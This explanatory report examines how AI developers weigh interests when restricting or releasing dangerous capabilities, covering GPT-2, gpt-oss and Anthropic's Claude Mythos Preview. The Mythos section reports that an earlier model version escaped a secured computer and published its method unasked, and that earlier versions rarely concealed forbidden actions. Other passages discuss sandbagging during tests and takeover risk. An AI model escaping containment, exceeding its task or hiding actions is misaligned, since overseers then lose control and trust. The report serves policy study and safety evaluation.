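# How AI developers weigh developer, user, public and downstream interests when they restrict or release dangerous capabilities

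## What a release decision is and whom it affects

A release decision is a developer's choice about who may use an AI model, in what form, when and under what conditions. The choice is hardest when the model has a dual-use capability, meaning one that is useful for both protection and attack. For example, a model that can find flaws in software can help a programmer repair them or help a criminal use them to break in.

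Anthropic, an American AI company, faced such a choice in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software flaws faster than people can repair them. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices, and built an attack that would have let a criminal run a fake bank website indistinguishable from the real one. In April Anthropic gave the model to about 50 partners that build or maintain essential software and kept it from the general public. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on that programme, that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent severe misuse of such a model.

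Anthropic also ran the model on open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain, and reported the flaws it found to the maintainers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted a tally of 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched as of 22 May. Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws, 5,087 reported and 629 patched as of 2 November, including flaws found by its other models. The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. These counts are rough because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports with no outside check, so some may be false alarms.

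Wider access would have given the model to more people who repair software and more people who attack it, when repairs were already far behind.

### The range of options

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) ranks forms of release on six levels, from fully closed to fully open. As a system becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study it more easily, but the developer has less control over what people do with it.

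| Form of release | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | What the developer can block or take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Use on its own machines | All access, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted access | Organisations or people the developer has approved | Use by a known group, if the developer hosts the model | Any recipient's access, though recipients may share it first |
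| Hosted access with safeguards | Anyone who signs up | Requests and answers | Single requests, single users, or the whole service |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Almost nothing | Nothing that people have already copied |

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues stressed in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that publishing weights is irreversible. Users can disable the safeguards or train the model further for harmful tasks. If the developer later fixes a fault, it cannot make anyone install the fixed version, and malicious users have reason to keep the old one.

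Hosted access gives the developer much more control. The developer can identify users, limit how many requests they send and block them at any time (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, *Beyond Release*, 2025). This control is incomplete, because attackers steal access keys and can extract information about a model by querying it. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

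Whether to vet users and whether to host the model are separate choices. A developer can vet the people who download weights, although Solaiman considered this unreliable because recipients can pass the files on. It can also host one model for everybody and relax the safeguards for some users. For example, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals use its models without certain blocks on cyber misuse. Developers also choose when to release. In a staged release, the developer publishes in steps and watches what happens after each. A defender-first window gives selected defenders the capability before wider release.

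### Four interests

The developer has revenue, market position and its declared mission at stake. Restricting a model reduces sales and leaves room for competitors, while releasing it exposes the developer to blame when someone misuses it. But restriction can also benefit the developer. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the Mythos programme "a fantastic PR move". Publishing a model's weights can also benefit the developer. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, acknowledged that it gains from an ecosystem built around them. So a cautious or generous release is not, by itself, evidence that a developer put the public first.

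Users lose a useful tool when a developer restricts it, and safeguards hinder lawful work because a defender's request to find a flaw can look like an attacker's. Users of a hosted model also hand their prompts to the developer and accept that it may change the model without notice. Users who run open weights themselves avoid both problems but must pay for the hardware. Solaiman and colleagues put the cost of the graphics processors needed to run Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at $200,000 or more, not including servers. Many people therefore cannot run a model that is formally open to them.

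Downstream parties are the businesses and programmers who build on a model, and the people their products reach. Under hosted access, the builders' products depend on a service that the developer can change, block or withdraw. With open weights, builders can keep one version for as long as they like, but they may also keep its faults, since nobody can make a small software firm update the model in its product.

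For the public, release can mean more fraud, break-ins and fabricated news. It can also mean safer software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, which protects people who have never heard of the model. Restricting a model gives up some of that protection and leaves a few large companies deciding who gets a powerful tool. Solaiman pointed out that the people most affected by AI systems rarely work in those companies.

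### Defenders without access and outsiders who never used the model

If the comparison sets only a developer's customers against the attackers it wants to stop, two groups drop out of it.

One affected group is the defenders whom the developer refuses. Fifty partners are few compared with the organisations that run vulnerable software, and Anthropic wrote that as many of those organisations as possible urgently needed to strengthen their defences. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to the same ability. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal the weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. A volunteer maintainer usually can do none of this. If the well-funded attacker gains the ability sooner than the maintainer, the restriction delays the defender longer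 than the attacker.

This argument shows that "attackers" is too broad a category, since a restriction may work well against opportunists and barely affect a foreign intelligence service. It does not settle the matter in favour of release, and Commey does not say that it does. Low-skilled attackers have hardly any other way to get the new ability, so a public release gives them nearly all of it, and the developer cannot recall published weights.

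The other group is people who never used the model but still live with the consequences, including software maintainers. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes radare2, a tool for taking programs apart, which the programmer pancake maintains as a hobby and mostly alone. It has over a million lines of code. In October 2026 pancake applied to have Anthropic scan the project and two weeks later received 372 reports, all apparently genuine. The project's rules call for fixing and disclosing a known flaw within 24 hours. pancake was glad of the scan, but Anthropic reported in May that other maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

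A release decision also affects the businesses that run the maintainers' code. In Hindustan Times' *AI Is Finding Bugs That Hackers Can Exploit. Get Ready for Bugmageddon*, Anthony Alvernaz, co-founder of an accounting-software company, compares a company's own code to the top layer of a cake, with layers of open-source software underneath. Repairs to those lower layers take time to reach the business. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports an estimate by the security firm Tuskira of three to five months between a private report to a maintainer and a working fix inside a business. In that time, public databases must list the flaw, commercial scanners must pick it up, and the business must test the patch in case it breaks something else. The estimate adds up typical delays, so individual cases will vary widely. Until the fix is in place, the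 customers whose records the business holds remain exposed, although nobody consulted them about the model.

### Substitutes, marginal risk and safety externalities

A substitute is another model or route that gives an actor about the same capability. If Anthropic turns someone away but they can buy a different model that finds the same flaw, they have a substitute. Commey points out that whether a model is a substitute depends on the task, since it may replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out a whole intrusion.

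The dispute over Mythos Preview was partly about this. Schneier wrote that the claim that it was better at finding vulnerabilities was "just not true", and complained that Anthropic would not release details of its data. He offered no comparison of his own. Anthropic pointed to outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, which reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multistep cyberattacks. But Anthropic conceded that many generally available models could already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and that they were worse at exploiting them. On that evidence, other models could do much of the work of finding flaws but were much weaker substitutes for carrying out attacks.

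Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what substitutes already make possible. Suppose a spammer can already write convincing fake reviews with a free model. Releasing a second free model of equal skill would add almost nothing to the harm. If no existing model could write a convincing review, the release would account for nearly all of the harm. Marginal risk also depends on the user, because a government can afford a $100,000 substitute that a teenager can't.

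A safety externality is harm or protection that a decision brings to people outside it, without a matching loss or gain for the decision-maker. When a fraudster uses a paid model to empty a pensioner's bank account, the developer keeps the subscription fee and the pensioner bears the loss. The Firefox repairs are an externality of the opposite kind, because users gain protection without paying Anthropic for it. In Commey's model, a private laboratory counts its profit but only a share of the harm, so it can release an AI model that society would be better off without. A company that earns nothing from protecting strangers can also restrict its models too much.

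### GPT-2 and the origin of staged release

Developers were arguing about whether to release models well before models could break into computers. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019). It published only a 124-million-parameter version because it feared fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and was unsure that it was right.

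OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May and a 774-million version in August. The full weights followed on 5 November (Synced, *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model*, 2019), 264 days after the announcement. Meanwhile, partners studied the model. Cornell researchers had people rate the credibility of its text out of ten. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest. A Middlebury Institute team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95 per cent of the largest model's text, which the company judged too little to rely on alone.

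Critics quoted in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) called the delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model a publicity stunt, or pointless because others could rebuild it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, estimated that rebuilding the model cost about $100,000, which was too much for small organisations but not for governments running disinformation campaigns. He still valued the extra time the delay provided, but did not know which choice was right.

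OpenAI concluded in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", and admitted that it could not know of every threat. This finding cannot show whether the staged release prevented harm or there was little harm to prevent.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages by model size and eventually published every version, whereas Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview by recipient and did not release the weights. The feared harms now include biological weapons and attacks on essential infrastructure. Developers also now write down more of their rules in advance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers twelve companies with published safety frameworks, which are policies that tie a model's capability levels to required safeguards and decisions. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and nine state conditions for halting a deployment. California's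 Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Capability thresholds are still an incomplete guide to release. Commey observes that two equally capable models can call for different decisions if attackers have a substitute for only one of them, or if defenders can put one to use faster.

A release decision can be described by who made it, whose interests they counted, what test they applied and whom they left out. OpenAI made the decision on GPT-2 after hearing from partners and outside experts. It counted the interests of likely victims of misuse and of people with beneficial uses for the model. It weighed factors including ease of use, demand and the likelihood that others would replicate the model, but set no fixed threshold. Small organisations that could not afford to rebuild GPT-2 had to wait until November.

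## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before publishing weights

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two text-only models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one runs on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller needs only 16 GB. With GPT-2, OpenAI had published larger versions over nine months while watching for misuse. This time it published everything at once. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it could not take the weights back, so it had to do its testing beforehand.

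### The procedure in the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), governed the decision in its 15 April version. It covers only severe harm, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

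A model has High capability if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm. In biology and chemistry, this means giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. In cybersecurity, one way to reach High is to automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A model has Critical capability if it opens a new route to severe harm, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and it must stop developing a Critical model until it has worked out what safeguards would be enough.

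The procedure starts with automated tests. If OpenAI plans to publish the weights, the testers should also train the model further, as an attacker might. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for more research. For a High model, it also judges the safeguards.

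The group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision, and can accept remaining risks or decide without the group. The same person appoints the group's members and chair. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The procedure has no step for weighing the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding one, and nobody outside the company has a vote.

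The capability finding nearly determines whether a developer should release an open-weight model. OpenAI lists three main ways to protect a High model from malicious users: refusals that users cannot get around, monitoring, and limiting access to trusted people. None of these is reliable once the weights are public, so OpenAI would have had almost no safeguards to offer if gpt-oss had reached High.

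### Why OpenAI tested a modified model

Developers of earlier open models often estimated the danger by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is the OpenAI study behind the decision to release gpt-oss. The researchers objected that counting refusals tests only the version the developer ships. On long questions about making biological threats, the shipped version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers modified it, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 per cent.

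The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing one further. They then used OpenAI's own training methods to do what such an attacker might, making one version of gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in biology and another as capable as possible at hacking. They gave both versions access to tools such as a web browser and released neither. They left out AI research because they judged the model to be far from High capability in that area.

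OpenAI compared the modified model with o3, a closed model it had placed below High, and with three open models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long questions on making a threat | Lower | About equal to all three | Higher |
| Knowledge that specialists rarely write down | One point higher | About equal to Kimi K2 | Below the experts' consensus answers |
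| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek | Lower |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Lower | Clearly higher than all three | Lower |

The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. The modified model did slightly better on professional-level hacking puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model stayed below o3. On five simulated networks, where a model must link several steps into a complete intrusion, no model succeeded without help. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably be detected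 doing so on a live system.

The Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. That conclusion relied on comparisons with o3. Two months earlier, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had argued that no public test ruled out o3 giving substantial help with weapons. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), he thought it perhaps 35 per cent likely that o3, with its abilities fully drawn out, was above the thresholds in companies' safety policies. If o3 was above them, gpt-oss-120b, which scored close to it in biology, could have been too.

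### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: METR, which evaluates AI models; SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit; and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the study, unpublished details and a one-hour session with its researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. It added a test built from laboratory procedures that had never been online, so no model could have seen the answers in training. It also trained the biology model on more examples of faulty procedures, replaced an outdated virology test and tried a stronger set-up for the hacking tests.

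OpenAI declined three urgent recommendations from the reviewers. One was to measure how much an open model could help with requests that a closed model refuses. OpenAI replied that closed models already answered most of its test questions, which are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so the result would reveal little. This is a reasonable defence of the test as it stood, but it doesn't show how much gpt-oss would help someone whose real request a closed model had refused. The reviewers' task was to check the method, and OpenAI kept the decision to release.

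### The marginal risk method

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology, which is a question about marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a six-step method for answering such questions one kind of misuse at a time.

| Step | What the analyst has to establish | gpt-oss and biological weapons |
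|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources | A novice making a known threat; the tests simulated a much richer attacker, to find an upper limit |
| 2. Existing risk | How great the danger is without open models | OpenAI compared models' scores, which do not show how many people attempt attacks |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | The tests did not cover defences such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA |
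| 4. Marginal risk | What the open model adds to existing tools and closed models | Little on most tests, a clear lead on one |
| 5. Ease of defence | How well society could adapt | Wallace and colleagues called for investment in resilience but did not measure it |
| 6. Uncertainty | Which assumptions the result depends on | Harmless stand-in tasks, wide margins of error, small sets of training data |

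OpenAI did the fourth step thoroughly and was open about the sixth. It did much less on the second, third and fifth, which concern the world outside the model. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined were also incomplete.

The method can give opposite answers for different harms. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use the models too. They found considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, because open image models made these much easier to produce and defences were weak. Their finding on software assumed that better models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview finds flaws faster than people can repair them, which puts that assumption in doubt.

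The answer also depends on the point of comparison. The Preparedness Framework measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools of 2021, whereas OpenAI used rival models from summer 2025 for its question about open models. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found the modified gpt-oss generally better than that model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the review, and OpenAI's follow-up tests showed that they were competitive with the modified gpt-oss, so it looked like a smaller advance than it would have before their release.

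The scores probably overstate how much more dangerous gpt-oss was than rival open models, because the researchers gave gpt-oss extra training and a browser but ran the rivals largely as released. An attacker could improve those models too.

### Benefits and costs for downstream parties

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) claimed that organisations building on the models would benefit from running them on their own machines, which keeps sensitive data in-house, and from training them on specialised data. OpenAI had worked on such uses with AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake. It expected the models to help emerging markets and small organisations that lack the budget for closed models. It also put no direct training pressure on the models' written reasoning, so that researchers could study it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes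 for finding new safety problems.

The strongest evidence of benefit concerned health. On HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, the larger model came close to o3, and OpenAI argued that this could matter most where privacy and cost rule out hosted models. But OpenAI did not quantify any of these benefits, and mostly described the advantages of open models in general. If Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 already gave attackers most of what gpt-oss offered, they also gave clinics and small firms much of it. A fair comparison would count only the benefits and risks that gpt-oss added. Its modest hardware needs probably added to both, because a model that fits on one processor is easier for clinics and attackers to run. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their scores did not capture ease of use.

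Downstream businesses would also, in some cases, have to add their own safeguards to match those in OpenAI's hosted products. Both gpt-oss models were worse than OpenAI's closed o4-mini at following a business's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test, the larger model succeeded 78 per cent of the time and the smaller 64 per cent, against 92 per cent for o4-mini. Both also gave more false answers to factual questions than o4-mini did. If a business did not add the safeguards it needed, its customers would bear the consequences.

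### How small steps add up

Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a test of dangerous knowledge, and each developer feels free to publish a model that scores three points more than the last. After ten releases the best open model scores 80. Each developer can truthfully report that its own release added little, but together they have made a dangerous ability available to anyone. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem themselves, writing that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk because a series of releases could reach High or Critical without any single large jump.

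OpenAI's procedure addressed this in August 2025 by requiring gpt-oss to stay below High regardless of what rival models could do. A fixed limit prevents gradual escalation only by the developer that keeps it, and others can still release more dangerous models. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its own safeguards, on certain conditions, if a rival releases a High model without comparable safeguards, and DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 defines its tiers relative to rival models.

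Governments could set a common limit for developers. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, considered this in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently, and advised the government to track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. It also acknowledged that waiting for evidence could mean finding proof of a danger only after developers had built or released the dangerous model.

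### Greenblatt's case for accepting a deadly release

OpenAI defended the release by arguing that gpt-oss stayed below High. Greenblatt, writing on 9 June 2025, considered an open model that did cross such a threshold and could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He expected its release to kill about 100,000 people a year on average, but still thought it would probably do more good than harm.

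Greenblatt's estimate of deaths comes mainly from a small chance of a very large disaster. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and he thought such open models would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". A rise of exactly 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the rise must be about 0.33 points, or some of the pandemics must be far worse than COVID-19. He called the figure very uncertain and said it depended on how many slightly competent bioterrorists there are and on whether early attacks would inspire imitators.

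He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary benefits of open weights over a hosted release were that large. On this comparison alone, the developer should keep the weights closed. This assumes that good safeguards on closed models would prevent most of the harm.

The argument for release is that it reduces a larger danger. Greenblatt put the chance that AI systems take control from humans at roughly 30 per cent, and the expected loss of life from this and other AI causes at perhaps 20 per cent of humanity. He thought open models reduce this danger by letting researchers outside the companies study and modify capable systems, and by making the public more aware of what AI can do.

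Twenty per cent of 8.2 billion people is about 1.6 billion expected deaths, so lowering the risk of a takeover by one part in 16,000 would offset a year of the bioweapon deaths. If open models instead raised that risk by one part in 16,000, they would double the expected deaths from their release. Greenblatt said this could happen because open models also help outsiders make AI more powerful. He said that he would not fully justify his view that the net effect was good. The conclusion therefore depends on whether open models raise or lower the risk of a takeover, which nobody has measured.

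Commenters attacked several of the assumptions:

- On LessWrong, one commenter found little sign that safety researchers used the largest open models at all. They mostly used small ones, so a developer could publish small models and get most of the benefit with less danger. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was uncertain, but expected researchers to move to larger models.
- Another pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways to do great damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt accepted that this lowers the risk substantially, but replied that a few attempts would be enough for probabilities as low as his.
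- A third worried that a dangerous model could hide its abilities during testing, so that its developer would publish it by mistake.
- On the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter calculated from deaths since 1900 that pandemics kill an average of 2.36 million people a year at today's population. Greenblatt's 100,000 would add about 4 per cent. He answered that more formal estimates from expert surveys existed but were not yet public.

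Greenblatt did not campaign for such releases, which he called "a large tax in blood". He thought a company that made one would be acting aggressively and unilaterally unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision. The people who might die in a pandemic include many who would never use the model. He wanted companies to keep their safety commitments, remove virology data from training and press for better screening of DNA orders. He thought open weights would probably become harmful once models could speed up AI research by about half, or survive and spread on their own. He also thought the case for publishing weights would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models.

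### Open models since August 2025

Wallace and colleagues thought even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. Open models have kept advancing since. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, described what appeared to be a major step by Chinese open models towards closing the gap with closed models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the best closed models were about six months ahead, a lead that had stayed about the same for several years.

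Open models can cross a fixed capability threshold even if they stay the same distance behind the leading closed models. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's tests could complete a simulated intrusion unaided. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview had completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated multistep attacks. If open models stayed six months behind, one of similar ability would appear by about autumn 2026.

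Astral Codex Ten argued that this lead would limit the danger of a takeover by open models if the closed models were aligned, meaning they reliably acted as people intended. The closed models would then have six months to warn people and prepare. The early record for software is less encouraging. Almost seven months after selected partners gained access to Mythos Preview, maintainers had not patched most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

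## Claude Mythos Preview: access for selected defenders only

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card of more than 240 pages for Claude Mythos Preview, describing the model's abilities and risks and the tests behind those findings. Developers normally publish a system card when they put a model on sale, and this was Anthropic's first for a model that the general public could not buy. OpenAI had released gpt-oss after finding that it stayed below a written threshold, whereas Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its written policy did not require it to.

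### From training to a restricted release

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) traces the decision to early signs in training that the model would have very strong general abilities. These signs worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal alignment review before letting staff use a model widely. The review was meant to make sure the model would not damage Anthropic's own systems. The model passed, and Anthropic began using an early version internally on 24 February.

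Tests then showed a large jump in hacking ability. The model could find zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in major operating systems and web browsers. It could also write exploits, or working attacks, for them without human help. Anthropic reasoned that broad access would speed up attackers as well as defenders, so it gave the model only to a small number of partners for defensive work.

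One test used flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla had fixed in the next version. The earlier model Claude Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, whereas Mythos Preview did so 181 times. But the test covered only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack, so it did not show that the model could take over an ordinary user's computer.

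Outside testers found similar strengths and limits. The model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert more than ten hours. An early version failed on a simulated industrial control network and could not find a new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The simulated networks lacked the defensive tools that many real ones have. Anthropic concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks on its own.

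In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) acknowledged that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to generate publicity. He still thought the caution was justified and that extra time for trusted teams was a reasonable trade-off. He looked up the fix for a flaw Anthropic had described in the operating system OpenBSD and found that the surrounding code was indeed about 27 years old. He also cited maintainers who had recently started receiving good AI-written reports from other sources.

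### Why the safety policy did not decide the case

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, the day Mythos Preview went into internal use, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced it on 2 April, five days before the announcement. Anthropic assessed the model against each of the policy's four capability thresholds.

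| Threshold | What a model above it can do | Anthropic's judgement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Hard to tell whether it crossed; safeguards kept the risk very low but not negligible |
| New chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help expert-backed teams to cause far more damage than COVID-19 | Not crossed; risk would stay low even after a general release |
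| High-stakes sabotage | Carry out sabotage, inside organisations that rely on it, that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Applies; risk very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| Automated research | Replace a developer's research staff, or double the pace of AI progress | Not crossed, but with less confidence than for any earlier model |

None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy concerns cyberattacks, so a model could find flaws in every major operating system without approaching a threshold on that account. Anthropic stated in a footnote to the system card that the policy was not its reason for withholding the model. OpenAI's framework tracks cyberattacks, so a comparable OpenAI model would have faced a formal cyber assessment before release.

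Version 3 also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow the industry recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace.

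The main obligations now concern analysis and publication. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the dangers of its models, the safeguards in place and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. Anthropic must also publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments, and grade its own progress.

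The research organisation GovAI gave this change qualified support. Its *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company will not keep, and that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on when making important decisions. He described flexibility as the policy's basic design principle.

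In this case, Anthropic used the flexibility to be more cautious than the policy required. Version 3.1 makes explicit that Anthropic may hold back a model in circumstances the policy does not cover. But a voluntary restriction leaves outsiders with few commitments to hold the company to. The policy did not specify who should receive a restricted model or when a restriction should end, and Anthropic's account of the decision did not name the person or committee who made it.

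### The late risk discussion

Version 3.0 of the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how a new model changed its risk analysis when it publicly deployed a significantly more capable model. It also had to publish one within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models.

Anthropic published the risk discussion on 7 April, 42 days after internal use began. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that this was probably too late because the launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. If giving them access counted as public deployment, Anthropic should have published the discussion when it did so.

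The policy did not define public deployment. One commenter thought that the phrase naturally meant access for members of the public, which Anthropic had not given. Others replied that Anthropic had cited this requirement in the system card to explain why it was publishing the discussion. The critic was less sure that Anthropic had broken the 30-day rule. The 30 days run from the date Anthropic determines that a model poses significant added risks. The policy set no deadline for that determination, so Anthropic could delay the start of the period by deciding later.

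The critic thought the episode mattered little for catastrophic risk, except as a sign of whether Anthropic could follow its own checklists. The episode also mattered to the partners. In one test, a simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a secured computer and contact a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method, unasked, on several obscure public websites. In fewer than one interaction in 100,000, earlier versions also appeared to conceal actions they recognised as forbidden. Anthropic saw no clear case of this in the final version, but it had shared earlier versions with some outside pilot users. It may have warned those users privately. People who relied on the partners' software could not have known about these risks before 7 April.

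Anthropic (2026) changed its approach to such updates in version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May.

### Project Glasswing's partners and terms

Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared the model, began with eleven named partners, all of them American: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

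Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, which included searching their own systems and open-source software for flaws, testing finished programs without seeing the source code, and simulating attacks on their own networks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the free usage ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced. The programme therefore cost Anthropic money at first, but it also introduced large customers to an expensive new product.

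Anthropic did not block partners' requests, because defenders also need to search for flaws and write exploits. Instead it monitored three kinds of activity:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing computer worms, which rarely have an innocent purpose.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits, which can be legitimate but could cause serious harm.
- Ordinary dual uses, such as looking for vulnerabilities, which are usually harmless.

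Anthropic planned to block the prohibited uses in capable models on general sale and, in many or most cases, the high-risk dual uses as well. Glasswing partners had abilities that ordinary customers would not get, so Glasswing's safety depended heavily on choosing trustworthy organisations and noticing misuse quickly.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before gaining access. The new group included more organisations in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and many suppliers whose code other organisations use. Anthropic chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million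 people.

Anthropic did not name the new members. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* identified two of them, the security companies Netskope and Rubrik, through its sources. Keeping the list private may protect members from attackers, but it prevents outsiders from checking how consistently Anthropic applied its test.

In October Anthropic moved the partners into its Cyber Verification Program, which now has three levels of access for security professionals. Organisations can apply for the level that suits their work.

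### Ten thousand flaws and the shortage of repairs

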